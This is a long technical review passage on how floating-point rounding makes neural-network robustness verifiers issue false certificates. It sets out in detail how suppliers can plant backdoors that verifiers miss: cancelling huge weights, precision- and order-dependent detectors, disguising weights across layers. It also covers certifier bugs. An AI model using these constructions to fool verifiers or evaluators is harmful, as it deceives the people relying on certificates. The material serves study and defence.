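The last step can end anywhere between 0 and 10^-5 past the boundary. If these overshoots are spread evenly, each path reaches the nearest part of the boundary, and the verifier overestimates every safe radius by the same distance, then it wrongly certifies the images whose overshoot is smaller than this error. Under these assumptions, a rate of 15.8% implies an error of 0.158 × 10^-5, or about 1.6 × 10^-6. The same calculation gives 6 × 10^-6 for the network with positive weights and 2.6 × 10^-7 for β-CROWN. If many paths missed the nearest part of the boundary, the true errors are larger.

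Float32 rounding in the network seems too small to explain the solver's figures. If rounding moves the margin of this shallow network by 10^-6 logits, and the margin changes by 5 logits per unit of distance, the boundary shifts by 2 × 10^-7. That is close to the estimate for β-CROWN but only an eighth of the estimate for the solver on the ordinary network. The solver itself works in float64, whose rounding errors are millions of times smaller, so they also seem too small unless some step amplifies them enormously.

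The solver's tolerances are about the right size. Gurobi's default tolerance of 10^-6 for ordinary constraints also applies to the dual constraints, which help test whether a solution is optimal. Loosening the dual constraints could let the solver accept a margin as the smallest when a slightly smaller one exists, which is an error in the unsafe direction.

Gurobi's separate tolerance for integer variables, 10^-5, is a less likely cause. The network with positive weights has by far the highest failure rate, yet its hidden units need no binary variables, because positive weights and pixel values keep them always active.

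Solver tolerance therefore probably accounts for more of the 1,531 wrong certificates than rounding in the network does. Other faults are possible, such as the verifier passing slightly wrong bounds to the solver. Repeating the experiment with a feasibility tolerance of 10^-9, which Gurobi recommends for problems on the edge of infeasibility, would help separate the causes. If the solver causes the errors, even a perfect model of the network's float32 arithmetic would not prevent them.

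The neural network attacks also use only the weak threat model, so some of the adversarial examples may lie just outside the true ball. This probably matters little for the solver. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, float32 rounding changes a distance of about 1 by roughly 10^-7, and the typical overshoot among the wrong certificates would be several times larger. For β-CROWN, the rounding error and the overshoot are of similar size, so a good part of the 53 successes might disappear under the strong model.

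### Choosing both against a conservative certifier

Murray applied the idea to the exact-arithmetic Lipschitz certifier, where any failure must come from rounding in the network. The attacker chooses both the image and the radius.

The search starts from a test image and uses a standard attack, DeepFool, to find a nearby image in another class. It then repeatedly halves the line between them until it finds two points on opposite sides of the decision boundary, with the second inside the first's certified radius. Finally, it moves the certified point outwards as far as it can while the certificate still covers the other point. Murray stopped after 30 counterexamples for each of the three image networks in each number format, and confirmed every one in exact arithmetic.

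The search's objective was to make the radii as large as possible, but they reach only 2 × 10^-6 in float32 and 5 × 10^-15 in float64. The largest float32 radius is about 70,000 times smaller than 0.141, the smallest standard radius for these networks. One grey level in an 8-bit image is 0.0039, so a ball of radius 2 × 10^-6 around such an image contains no other 8-bit image.

The condition for a false certificate explains these sizes. Suppose the attacker has removed all the slack, and the real margin falls by a fraction k of the permitted Lε. The conservatism is then (1 − k)Lε. If the two deviations together contribute at most D logits, the certificate can be false only if

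ε ≤ D / ((1 − k)L)

In the example from the first section, L was 5 and the real margin fell by 0.9 logits out of the permitted 1.5, so k is 0.6. With D = 10^-6 logits, the largest vulnerable radius is 10^-6 / (0.4 × 5), or 5 × 10^-7. In float64, D is about 5 × 10^8 times smaller, so the radius drops to about 10^-15. Both radii fall inside Murray's ranges, although the inputs to the formula are invented.

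At a standard radius of 0.3, the same formula requires a D of 0.6 logits, which is 600,000 times too large. With a D of 10^-6, the attacker would need an input where k is almost 1, meaning that the real margin falls by more than 99.9999% of the permitted amount. A linear classifier meets this condition automatically, because k is exactly 1 in the direction of the boundary. In a network with eight hidden layers, the worst cases of all the layers would have to coincide almost exactly, which ordinary training is very unlikely to produce. Choosing the input is therefore enough to defeat a complete verifier at a standard radius, but probably not a Lipschitz certifier.

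### Boundary radii without an attacker

Some users reach the boundary unintentionally, because a tool that reports the largest radius it can certify leaves almost no slack. Only the method's conservatism then protects the result. An exact method has no conservatism, and about half the radii reported for the random linear classifiers are slightly too large.

Complete verifiers usually find the largest radius by trial and error, so the remaining slack depends on how finely they search. With the spacing of 0.002 that Bosman and colleagues used, and the loss of 100 logits per unit of radius assumed earlier, the slack left over is between 0 and 0.2 logits. With an even spread, an error of 10^-5 logits endangers one such certificate in 20,000. A finer search increases the risk in proportion:

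| Spacing of tested radii | Largest slack left, in logits | Share with slack below 10^-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10^-4 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10^-6 | 10^-4 | 1 in 10 |
| 10^-7 | 10^-5 | nearly all |

The corresponding estimate at a standard radius was one image in a million. Even the coarsest search is therefore 50 times riskier, though still safe for most purposes.

Complete verification is slow enough to discourage finer searches. In the configuration that Bosman and colleagues preferred, one image took on average about 12 queries and three and a half hours of processor time. Reducing the spacing from 0.002 to 10^-7 would add 14 or 15 queries, all close to the boundary, where Jia and Rinard found the solver slowest. A closed-form certifier avoids this problem because it computes its largest radius in one step and prints every digit.

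Benchmarks can also push radii towards the boundary. Images with plenty of slack are easy to verify, so they are a poor test of a verifier's speed. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) chose a separate radius for each image, between 0 and 16/255, using a procedure similar to binary search that lowers the radius after a violation and raises it after a proof. Ten halvings of that range would bring a radius within 6 × 10^-5 of the boundary, or 0.006 logits at the same assumed rate, which is still well above ordinary rounding errors. After 20 halvings, the gap would be about 6 × 10^-6 logits, small enough that rounding could determine the verdict.

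### What does the attacker gain?

Floating-point unsoundness usually matters very little when only the input or the radius is chosen to cause failure, at least if the goal is to make the network misclassify something. For example, if a dimmed image has a worst margin of 10^-6 logits at a per-pixel limit of 0.1, and the margin falls by 100 logits per unit of radius, it disappears when the limit rises to 0.10000001. An attacker who may exceed the limit by that much doesn't need rounding error. Jin and colleagues' attacks on neural networks find the adversarial example first, so the false certificate doesn't help cause the misclassification.

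The exact radius is rarely meaningful in itself. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends limits on the size of a perturbation as a minimal requirement for using a network in security-critical settings. On that view, with a radius of 0.1, a perturbation of 0.0999999 is about as dangerous as one of 0.1000001. A certificate that fails only for perturbations very close to its radius still rules out almost everything the user was worried about.

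The attacker also needs a way to deliver the input. Saving an image in an ordinary 8-bit file changes each pixel by up to 0.002, about 10,000 times the noise that Jia and Rinard add in one round, which would destroy most of these counterexamples. Sending raw floating-point values to the network avoids the rounding, but many systems accept only image files or camera frames.

A false certificate could be more useful to an attacker where software acts on certificates automatically, for instance by accepting an input only if the verifier certifies it. But such a system has a bigger weakness, because a certificate guarantees only that the prediction is constant around an input, and that prediction may be wrong, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*. An attacker can submit an image that is already adversarial and lies far enough inside the wrong class to earn a genuine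 certificate. Published radii can also narrow an attacker's search by showing where no adversarial example exists.

There may be few such systems to attack. Jin and colleagues knew of no deployed implementation of certified robustness when they wrote, and Cullen and colleagues still describe the research as having low technology readiness.

Jia and Rinard take the stricter view that a verifier that ignores floating point gives no safety guarantee against malicious inputs. They are right about proof, because their counterexamples violate the exact property that MIPVerify certifies. This matters in practice when someone relies on that exact property. For example, the certificate could be a step in a larger formal proof, or a contract could penalise any misclassification inside the certified radius. In either case, a counterexample at the edge of the ball counts as much as one near the centre.

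## What if the network or the machine it runs on is chosen to cause failure?

The attacks on honestly trained networks needed an input or a radius right at the boundary, because ordinary rounding errors are small. An attacker who supplies the weights can raise the error to a tenth of a logit or more, which is enough to falsify certificates for ordinary images at standard radii.

### How a cancelled constant leaves an error behind

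When one layer adds a large constant and a later layer subtracts it, the rounding error from the addition remains. For a constant of a million, that error can be about 0.03 in float32. A constant of 2^24 can erase a value such as 0.30.

The constant has no effect in real arithmetic, so if a verifier assumes real arithmetic, the slack and the conservatism stay the same while the deviation grows with the constant. A moderate constant adds noise to the logits. A constant large enough to wipe out a small term can act as a switch. A neuron outputs 1 if the machine keeps the term and 0 if it loses it, and the attacker can use that neuron to change the network's answers in any way.

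### A backdoor that MIPVerify does not find

Zombori and colleagues built a switch of this kind to attack MIPVerify. Their simplest network has one input x between 0 and 1. Its early neurons compute a value B that equals 1 for x up to 0.5 and falls below 1 for larger x. The next neuron computes

C = max(ω·B − ω + 1, 0)

where ω is 2^54 or more. When x is at most 0.5, the large terms cancel and C is 1. When x is even slightly larger, ω·B drops far below ω and C is 0. Each value of C corresponds to a class, so the network's answer changes at 0.5.

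The running network behaves this way as long as it adds the 1 last, but the solver inside MIPVerify may add it earlier. In float64, numbers just above 2^54 are 4 apart, so ω + 1 − ω gives 0, and one class seems to cover the whole input range. For all 8,500 combinations of ω and the slope of B that Zombori and colleagues tried, MIPVerify wrongly certified the input 0.75 against all possible changes, whether it used Gurobi or either of two other solvers.

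The rounding error here is in the verifier. The network computes the same value when run as it would in real arithmetic, so the certificate is false even under real arithmetic.

Zombori and colleagues then added the switch to a working MNIST classifier for which Tjeng and colleagues had reported an error of 4.38% at a radius of 0.1. The switch makes the network replace its prediction with the next digit when the top-left pixel, which is 0 in every MNIST image, exceeds 0.05. Every certified ball contains an image that triggers the switch, so the true error is 100%, but MIPVerify still reported 4.38%.

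Weights of 2^54 are easy to spot, so Zombori and colleagues also spread each one over 20 or 50 extra layers whose weights have the same product, which reduces the average weight to about 6.5 or 2.1, respectively. MIPVerify gave wrong certificates for at least 92% of these networks at the smallest ω and for all of them at larger values. The extra layers are also easy to spot, since the original classifier has only four layers.

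In preliminary tests on the backdoored classifier, the verifier Neurify reported all 1,000 images as safe, but it also produced infinities and NaNs, so a bug may have caused this. Of 980 images, nnenum wrongly certified 180 and RefinePoly wrongly certified 33, and both left the rest undecided. ReluVal, which could process only the one-input network, gave the right answer in every setting.

The proposed defence is to change every weight by a tiny random amount, for example one part in 10^9, before verification. The two large weights then no longer cancel, and their difference is typically in the millions. If the difference is negative, C is always 0 and the backdoor is off. If it is positive, the backdoor still works but no longer depends on the order in which the terms are added, so the verifier can find it. In a test of the second case, MIPVerify found the backdoor for 98.3% of the test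 images. The noise did not change the verdict on any image for the clean classifier.

Each outcome has a probability of about one half, so a single clean result is weak evidence about the original weights. The evaluator can repeat the test with independent random perturbations, and the chance that ten of them all disable the backdoor is about one in a thousand. Or the evaluator can approve and deploy only the perturbed network.

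### A network that removes CROWN's conservatism

The attack with dimmed images in the previous section failed against the incomplete verifier CROWN because CROWN overestimates how far the margin can fall. Jia and Rinard avoided this overestimate by building a network on which CROWN's bounds are exact.

The network takes a 13 × 13 image and passes it through a convolution and two small fully connected layers to a single neuron, u. The biases keep every ReLU before u active throughout the ball, so the network up to u is linear there and linear bounds are tight. The bias of u is the largest that never activates u, so the input to u is exactly 0 at the worst point of the ball. The two logits are u and the constant 10^-7.

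In real arithmetic, u is 0 everywhere in the ball and the second class wins by 10^-7. In float32, rounding near the worst point can push u above 10^-7. Jia and Rinard found inputs that do this for all five convolution implementations they tried, although CROWN had certified the network against them. CROWN also merges the always-active layers into one matrix, so its arithmetic differs from the network's.

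An adversary can disguise a suspiciously small margin of 10^-7 by adding a final layer that multiplies both logits by 10^7. The exact logits are then 0 and 1, and the rounding error grows to about the same size as the margin. Using several layers that each multiply by 10 would hide the scaling. Such scaling is a serious problem for any fixed tolerance on the margin.

The network has random weights and was built only to produce a wrong verdict around one input. It proves that an incomplete verifier can fail, but it doesn't show that a useful classifier could have the same flaw.

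### Biases that do not affect the Lipschitz constants

Murray did obtain false certificates on useful classifiers, even with the conservative, exact-arithmetic Lipschitz certifier described earlier. Murray took the MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from the earlier sections, gave every neuron in the last hidden layer the same huge bias, and gave the output layer biases that cancel it. Lipschitz constants depend on the weights and not the biases, so the certifier requires the same margin as before.

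The output layer now sums 128 products dominated by the huge bias, and the rounding errors of that sum remain in the logits after the final subtraction. If the original deviations in the logits were between 10^-7 and 10^-6, the millionfold increase Murray reports brings them to between 0.1 and 1.

The huge bias also keeps every ReLU in that layer active, so negative values that the original network would have set to 0 now pass through. Murray describes this effect as small. The number of certified MNIST images falls from 9,574 to 9,549, and accuracy falls from 98.40% to 98.33%.

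| Network | Added bias | Radius | Refuted certificates | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 million | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 3 million | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 million | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

The test images and counterexamples are all ordinary 8-bit images, and the radii are standard. The same search found no counterexamples on the original networks. Because the search is incomplete, the true numbers of false certificates are probably higher. CIFAR-10 may have the worst results because its images have less slack, though it also has the largest bias.

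The attacker can't raise the bias indefinitely, because the noise also changes predictions on unperturbed images. The Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks already lose some accuracy, though less than two percentage points. A switch avoids this trade-off because it does nothing until its trigger appears.

### Networks that behave differently on different machines

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that are triggered by the deployment environment instead of by something in the image. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output in real arithmetic, and practically sound if the bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce, including outputs that vary from run to run because the machine changes the order of addition.

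When interval arithmetic evaluates 1 + 1 + 2^24 from left to right, no rounding occurs, so its lower and upper bounds both equal the correct sum, 16,777,218. A float32 machine that starts with 2^24 loses both 1s to rounding and gets 16,777,216, which is outside the bounds. Szász and colleagues prove that the bounds contain the machine's result if interval arithmetic adds in the same order as the machine, but that this is not guaranteed in general if the order differs. More elaborate bound-propagation methods do much the same calculation for a plain sum, so they have the same weakness.

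Each of their networks contains a detector, a neuron that adds up fixed weights. The detector's output depends on the precision or order of the addition and controls a backdoor that replaces each predicted digit with the next one. The value ω is the smallest positive integer for which the format cannot represent ω + 1, which is 2^24 in float32 and 2^53 in float64.

| Network | What the detector adds up | Exact sum | When the backdoor is active |
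|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | ω + 1 − ω, with ω = 2^24 | 1 | In float32, where the sum is 0 (a second version reverses this) |
| Order1 | 15 rounds of: ω in four parts, then 1, then −ω in four parts | 15 | The sum is not 0 |
| Order2 | 512 copies of 1/256, then ω, then −ω | 2 | The sum is 0 |
| Order3 | 512 copies of 1, then ω, then −ω | 512 | The sum is 0 |

The backdoored networks are again built on the MNIST classifier that Zombori and colleagues used. The first precision network has an accuracy of 98.11% in float64 and 0.11% in float32, and the second has the reverse. Szász and colleagues ran the order networks on one computer in eight settings: two software libraries, each on the CPU and the GPU, with batches of 1 or 10 images. Order1's accuracy fell to 0.11% in five settings and Order2's in one, while Order3 never failed. For three of the four combinations of library and processor,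 changing the batch size alone turned Order1's backdoor on or off.

They then ran several verifiers on the first 100 test images. In the table below, "found" means that the verifier certified none of the images, and "missed" means that it certified nearly as many as the 94 to 97 certified on the clean network. The last column shows results for the backdoor of Zombori and colleagues, where "missed" means only that the verifier gave wrong certificates.

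| Verifier | Its own arithmetic | Precision | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 | Pixel-triggered backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify | float64, CPU | missed | found | missed | missed | missed |
| MN-BaB | float64, graphics card | missed | found | missed | missed | missed |
| β-CROWN | float32, CPU | missed | found | missed | missed | not tested |
| β-CROWN | float64, CPU and graphics card | missed | found | missed | missed | found |
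| GCP-CROWN | float64, CPU | missed | found | missed | missed | found |
| DeepPoly | float64, CPU | missed | found | found | missed | found |
| RefinePoly | float64, CPU | missed | found | found | missed | missed |
| DeepZ | float64, CPU | missed | found | found | missed | found |
| RefineZono | float64, CPU | missed | found | found | missed | solver error |

The exact sums explain much of this pattern. Order1's exact sum is 15, which activates the backdoor, so correct analysis in real arithmetic is enough to find it. For Order2, Order3 and the first precision network, the exact sum leaves the backdoor off. Verifiers that missed these backdoors were correct for real arithmetic but not for every possible floating-point execution. The float32 version of β-CROWN is an exception. Its precision test used the network that misbehaves in float64, and the exact sum activates that network's backdoor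 too, so the verdict was wrong even in real arithmetic.

The Order3 results are weaker evidence than the others because none of the eight settings activated the backdoor. No certificate for that network is known to be false on a real machine. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should cover every possible order anyway, since nobody can easily list the orders a complex system might use.

They suspect that finding the order with the smallest or largest result is computationally intractable. A verifier doesn't need to find it, though, because the worst-case factor γ_n from the section on rounding errors covers every order at once. In the three-number example, it allows an error of about 3, which is enough to cover the lost 2. The resulting bound is looser. Murray's floating-point check uses this looser bound, but it still covers only one number format at a time.

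These backdoors change all predictions in the same way, so all images in a ball still get the same class. The certificates are false because each one is for a specific class, and the running network assigns a different class even to the centre of the ball. An attacker could keep ordinary accuracy high by combining the detector with a pixel trigger, as Szász and colleagues suggest.

Other researchers have built environment-dependent backdoors that were not designed to defeat certificates. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that moves the decision boundary close to a chosen input and amplifies numerical differences until the prediction flips on one type of accelerator. A correct verifier should not certify that input at a standard radius, because the boundary lies within that radius. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) describes a backdoor that activates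 only when a compiler translates the model for deployment. A certificate for the model before compilation is then little evidence of how the compiled program behaves.

### Coding errors in a certifier

Attackers can also exploit ordinary bugs in a certifier, often with less effort. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler and colleagues describe three flaws in an earlier Lipschitz certifier by Leino and colleagues, two from coding errors and one from rounding.

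The most damaging problem is a coding error in the power iteration that estimates the spectral norms. To avoid dividing by zero, the program adds 10^-9 to a vector's length before dividing by it. If a layer's weights are very small, this addition is larger than the length, and the estimated norm would be too low even in exact arithmetic.

Tobler and colleagues exploited floating-point unsoundness in a certifier using an ordinary MNIST network, not specially trained for robustness. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This left the network's function essentially unchanged but made the certifier's Lipschitz constants far too small. At a radius of 1.58, more than five times the standard one, the certifier reported that 98.42% of the test images were both correctly classified and robust. The researchers found counterexamples for 8,682 of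 the images it had certified.

The other coding error concerns ties. When the certifier looks for the strongest competitor, it should exclude only the winning class, but it excludes every class with the same logit as the winner. If all the logits are equal, no competitor remains and the input passes at any radius. An attacker can exploit this without controlling the weights, by using gradient descent to find an input for which all logits are practically zero. This worked on the MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks.

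The rounding flaw appears when weights are around 10^-38, near the bottom of the float32 range. The certifier computes a Lipschitz constant of 0, so it certifies every output at every radius. Tobler and colleagues demonstrated this on a toy network with two weights.

The coding error in the power iteration thus produced 8,682 confirmed false certificates on one data set, while Murray's biases produced 598 on three. The comparison is loose, because the radii and networks differ, but a buyer who worries about supplied weights should worry about bugs at least as much as rounding. Tobler and colleagues removed all three flaws by writing a new certifier in exact arithmetic and proving its code correct. This is the certifier that Murray's biased networks defeated, because the proof still assumes that the network runs in real arithmetic. (The proof also formally covers only networks without biases,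 but biases leave the Lipschitz argument unchanged.)

### Who would face a supplied network?

The threat arises when one party makes the network and another relies on its certificates. Zombori and colleagues consider an authority that certifies AI systems against official safety requirements. Jia and Rinard describe a company that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted network. Tobler and colleagues describe an attacker who posts a supposedly robust model online. Someone who trains and certifies their own network faces none of these attacks, unless the initial weights come from elsewhere. The power-iteration bug can survive training if an attacker chose those weights.

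A supplier can often plant a backdoor more easily without exploiting rounding errors. The MNIST backdoor needs them only because its trigger, a pixel above 0.05, lies inside the certified radius of 0.1. If the supplier raised the threshold to 0.5, the certificates would be true and the backdoor would still work for anyone who can brighten one corner pixel. A verifier that checks only small perturbations would miss this backdoor even if it handled rounding perfectly. Hiding a trigger in rounding errors is useful mainly when the trigger has to be too small to notice.

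Cheating on certification may be a more realistic motive. Robust networks are often less accurate than ordinary ones, so a supplier could gain from selling a fragile network with a robust network's certificates. The power-iteration bug made this possible with a few multiplications. A precision detector could in principle do the same by switching between a robust network that the verifier analyses and a fragile one that runs in float32.

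An environment-dependent backdoor can also pass ordinary tests. An evaluator who runs the first precision network in float64 measures 98.11% accuracy and has no reason to be suspicious. A customer who runs it in float32 would immediately notice an accuracy of 0.11%, but might not notice a backdoor that affects only a few inputs.

### Would simple checks find the attack?

Szász and colleagues say that their backdoors are easy to detect because the weights are large. A limit on weights and biases would also catch Murray's networks and the simplest version of the MIPVerify attack.

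An attacker can evade a limit on weight size by spreading a large weight over many layers, but the intermediate values still have to become just as large. An evaluator can look for these values by recording the sum of the absolute products in each neuron. In the MIPVerify attack, one branch carries the constant ω for every input, so the large values should appear even when the trigger is absent. They would be around 10^16, whereas the host classifier's logits stay below 1,000.

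This check can miss the network built against CROWN, which cancels moderate values almost completely and then magnifies what is left. The evaluator therefore has to follow the rounding error to the logits and compare it with the margin there. Murray's floating-point check does this, and it certifies no images on the three biased networks at the standard radii. It covers only fully connected networks so far, but a check of this kind doesn't have to recognise any particular attack.

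Running the network in several ways takes less work. Comparing float32 and float64 outputs on ordinary images exposes the biased networks and the precision detectors, but not the pixel-triggered backdoor, which has no effect on those images. To test for order detectors, an evaluator could shuffle the neurons within each layer, together with their weights, which changes the order of the sums but leaves the network the same in exact arithmetic. But Order3 would rarely react. On a machine that adds from left to right, its large weight has to land in first or second place among 513, which happens in about one shuffle in 256.

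Ordinary adversarial attacks may find a trigger that the verifier misses. Zombori and colleagues ran two attacks against the pixel-triggered backdoor. One succeeded on more than 30% of the images and the other on more than 90%. When they replaced the single pixel with a pattern of nine pixels, some bright and some dark, both rates fell below 3%, the same as for the clean network.

Random noise in the weights can expose several of these constructions if it is large enough to prevent the big constants from cancelling. Noise of one part in 10^9 is plenty for a constant of 2^54, but it would change a constant of 2^24 by less than 0.02, and float32 cannot store such a small relative change. Noise of one part in 10^4, which the clean MNIST classifier tolerates with no loss of accuracy, would change the smaller constant by up to about 1,700.

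The same noise should cause an obvious loss of accuracy in Murray's networks, because biases of a million would no longer cancel to within a logit. A sharp drop in accuracy under noise is therefore a warning sign. With noise of one part in 100, the clean classifier of Zombori and colleagues kept an accuracy of 98.11%, while the backdoored copy fell to 37.44%.

### Does fixing the deployment environment help?

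An environment detector gives the same result for the evaluator and the customer if both use the same number format, libraries, hardware and batch size, and the software always adds in the same order. Ordinary tests then apply to the system that will run. Bound propagation can also become practically sound if it follows the machine's exact order, precision and rounding rules.

The evaluator first has to know those details. Manino and colleagues point out that standard exchange formats for neural networks, such as ONNX, don't record enough of them. So the weights file alone doesn't determine the function the certificate is about. One alternative is to verify the code that performs the calculation, but the tools for this still handle only small networks. Graphics cards are a further difficulty because many of their algorithms change the order of operations from run to run.

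A certificate for one environment is also no longer guaranteed once that environment changes. A new driver, a different batch size or a faster convolution algorithm can change the order of the sums, and the evaluator would then have to repeat the verification or show that the old bounds still hold. A bound that covers every order is looser but remains valid after many of these changes.

Fixing the environment doesn't stop the other attacks. Murray's 598 counterexamples all come from one fully specified float32 execution. The pixel-triggered backdoor also works on a machine with a fixed order of addition, because the error is in the solver. In both cases, an evaluator who knew every detail of the machine could still issue a false certificate, unless the verifier accounted for rounding in the network and in its own calculations.

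## Do low-precision formats change the answer?

Most certificates are for networks that run in float32 or float64, but companies often run networks in shorter formats to save memory and time. These formats round thousands of times more coarsely than float32, so their errors can exceed the slack of some ordinary certificates.

The user may not know which format a network runs in. Du, Khan and colleagues explain in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) that serving software converts a published model to whatever format the machine uses, so one copy may run in bfloat16 and another in float16 because of a library default. Yao and colleagues add that a cloud provider can lower the precision to cut costs without the customer being able to tell.

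### How coarsely each format rounds

Float16 and bfloat16 both store a number in 16 bits. Float16 keeps 11 significant binary digits but cannot represent numbers above 65,504. Bfloat16 has about the same range as float32 but keeps only 8 digits. TF32 is an Nvidia format for matrix multiplication that rounds the inputs to 11 digits and adds the products in float32. Software can switch it on for a network that is nominally float32. The 8-bit format E4M3 keeps 4 digits. (Another 8-bit format, int8, stores whole numbers with a shared scale. Its rounding error is up to half a step whatever the size of the number, so it has no unit roundoff.)

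The worst-case factor for a sum of n products, γ_n, is close to n times u while that product is small.

| Format | Unit roundoff u | n·u for 784 products | n·u for 3,072 products |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 6.0 × 10^-8 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| float16, TF32 | 4.9 × 10^-4 | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| bfloat16 | 3.9 × 10^-3 | 3.1 | 12 |
| 8-bit E4M3 | 0.063 | 49 | 192 |

The bound stops being useful once n·u approaches 1. In the earlier example, a neuron's 784 absolute products add up to 20 and its true value is 0.5. In float32 the error is at most 0.0009. If every operation rounds to float16, γ_n is 0.47 and the bound is 9.3, which is too large to establish whether the neuron's true value is positive. With 3,072 products, γ_n is 3.5, so the bound allows an error 3.5 times the sum of the absolute products.

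Actual errors should be far smaller. If the rounding errors partly cancel, the √n estimate for the same neuron is about 0.27, and the estimate for zero-mean weights is about 0.02.

The bound also assumes that the machine rounds every addition to the short format. Many accelerators instead multiply float16 numbers and add the products in float32. The product of two numbers with 11 binary digits has at most 22, so float32 can hold it exactly. Errors then come only from the float32 additions, which contribute at most 0.0009 for the example neuron, and from converting the final sum back to float16, which contributes at most 0.0002. The bound therefore drops from 9.3 to about 0.001. In bfloat16 it would be about 0.003. A certifier designed for such hardware might prove something useful, but Murray leaves this to future work.

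### Counterexamples and certificates in float16

Murray repeated the search that chooses both the image and the radius, running the three image networks in float16 and rounding every operation to that format. The search again found 30 counterexamples for each network, at radii from about 4 × 10^-4 to 9 × 10^-3. These radii are 4,500 to 10,000 times larger than those in float32, which is consistent with the ratio of the unit roundoffs, 8,192.

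The largest radius, roughly 0.009, is about 16 times smaller than 0.141, the smallest standard radius for these networks. In float32 the gap was a factor of 70,000. A ball of radius 0.009 around an ordinary 8-bit image also contains other 8-bit images, because up to five pixels can change by one grey level.

Murray also rounded the weights to float16, while the certifier kept the Lipschitz constants of the original weights. This mismatch probably contributed little to the counterexamples, because rounding the weights shifts the margin by almost the same amount at two inputs less than 0.01 apart, and the check already uses the float16 margin at the first input. Most of the difference in margin between the two inputs must come from rounding during execution.

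The formula for the largest vulnerable radius shows how much easier an attack becomes at lower precision. In the earlier example at a standard radius of 0.3, an attacker in float32 needed the real margin to fall by more than 99.9999% of the permitted amount. If the deviations grow in proportion to the unit roundoff, a fall of 99.5% is enough in float16 and 96% in bfloat16. Inputs where the margin falls that much are still unusual for a deep network.

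No certifier that accounts for rounding has produced a float16 certificate for these networks. Murray's check certifies no input, with or without the extra float64 measurements. It rejects the CIFAR-10 network outright because n·u is 1.5 in the first layer. Its bounds are too large on the other networks. For example, on the two-layer network with invented weights, the bound on the margin's deviation rises from 0.0043 logits in float32 to more than 45 in float16. The comparator built from GPUPoly also certifies no input on the five image networks in float16.

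The original certificates may still be true. Murray used only float32 for the search around ordinary test images at standard radii, so the share of those certificates that float16 would break is unknown.

### How far the logits move in language models

The best recent measurements of the size of low-precision errors come from language models and don't test any certificates. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, Wu and Xu (2026) ran the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 short questions. They compared the logits for the first token (word fragment) of each answer with those from a float32 run, and took the largest change in any of the 152,064 logits for each question.

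| Version | Average largest change, in logits | Highest on any question | Questions with a different top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 0.033 | 0.13 | 0.6% |
| bfloat16 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 1.8% |
| bfloat16 with 8-bit weights | 0.97 | 2.3 | 4.4% |
| bfloat16 with unfused attention | 2.07 | 14.4 | 7.4% |

The bfloat16 errors are about eight times the float16 errors, which again matches the unit roundoffs.

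The last row shows that the format alone does not determine the error. Attention, the step where the model combines information from different tokens, involves two matrix products in a row. A fused implementation keeps the intermediate matrix in float32, while an unfused one rounds it to the working format before the second product. In float32, the two implementations differ by an average of 6 × 10^-5 logits and always choose the same token. In bfloat16, they differ by 2.08 logits and choose different tokens on 8% of the questions, even though an operator could describe either one as "the model in bfloat16".

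Even the batch size can change the answer. Running a question alone instead of in a batch of 50 moved the bfloat16 logits by 0.28 on average and changed the top token on 1% of the questions.

These figures overstate the change in a typical margin, because a margin depends on only two logits and the table reports the largest change among 152,064. Du and colleagues estimate that a single logit typically differs by about 0.026 between bfloat16 and float16, though their estimate comes mainly from a smaller model.

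Almost all changes in the top token occurred where the two leading logits were nearly tied. The median margin between them was 2.31 logits, and 39 of the 500 questions had a margin below 0.25. With float16, and with bfloat16 and fused attention, every change occurred on one of those 39 questions. With 8-bit weights, some changes occurred at larger margins, but all were below 1 logit. Rounding error likewise matters for a certificate almost only when the certified margin is close to zero.

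Du and colleagues compared whole answers instead of first tokens and found much larger effects. Across several models and benchmarks, 49% to 100% of answers differed between bfloat16 and float16, even though the models always chose the most likely token. One changed token alters the input to every later step. If each token had a 1% chance of changing, 63% of 100-token answers would have at least one changed token. A certificate covers a single classification, so the rate for one token is the better comparison.

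Many of these changes began with exact ties. The small model TinyLlama gave different answers to 59 of 100 mathematics questions, and in 30 of these cases the two leading logits were equal in bfloat16 at the step that Du and colleagues examined. Adjacent bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so two logits in that range that differ by a few hundredths can round to the same value. A classifier that stores its logits in bfloat16 can lose small margins in the same way, however accurate its earlier layers are.

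### How many certificates would be at risk?

In the earlier estimate, where 100 of 10,000 certified inputs had slack spread evenly below 0.1 logits, float32 rounding endangered 0.01 certificates. With an error of 0.03 logits, about the size of the float16 changes in Qwen, the expected number is

100 × (0.03 / 0.1) = 30

At the density measured for the AOL network, it would be about 114. But these figures combine the error of a language model with the slack of a different network, so they show only that errors of this size would no longer be negligible if the logits had a similar scale.

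Qwen's margins provide a check within one network. If the 39 margins below 0.25 are spread evenly, about 5 are smaller than the float16 error of 0.033, and the top token changed on 3 questions. For bfloat16, the same calculation gives about 40 questions, but only 9 changed. The estimate is the right order of magnitude for float16 and several times too high for bfloat16, partly because it uses the largest change among all the logits.

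Murray's networks provide another estimate, which also accounts for conservatism. Scaling down the roughly 600 refuted certificates on the deliberately biased networks gave an expected 0.0006 refutations among 22,500 certificates in float32. If refutations grow in proportion to the unit roundoff, the same search should refute about 5 of those certificates in float16 (roughly 2 per 10,000) and about 40 in bfloat16 (roughly 17 per 10,000).

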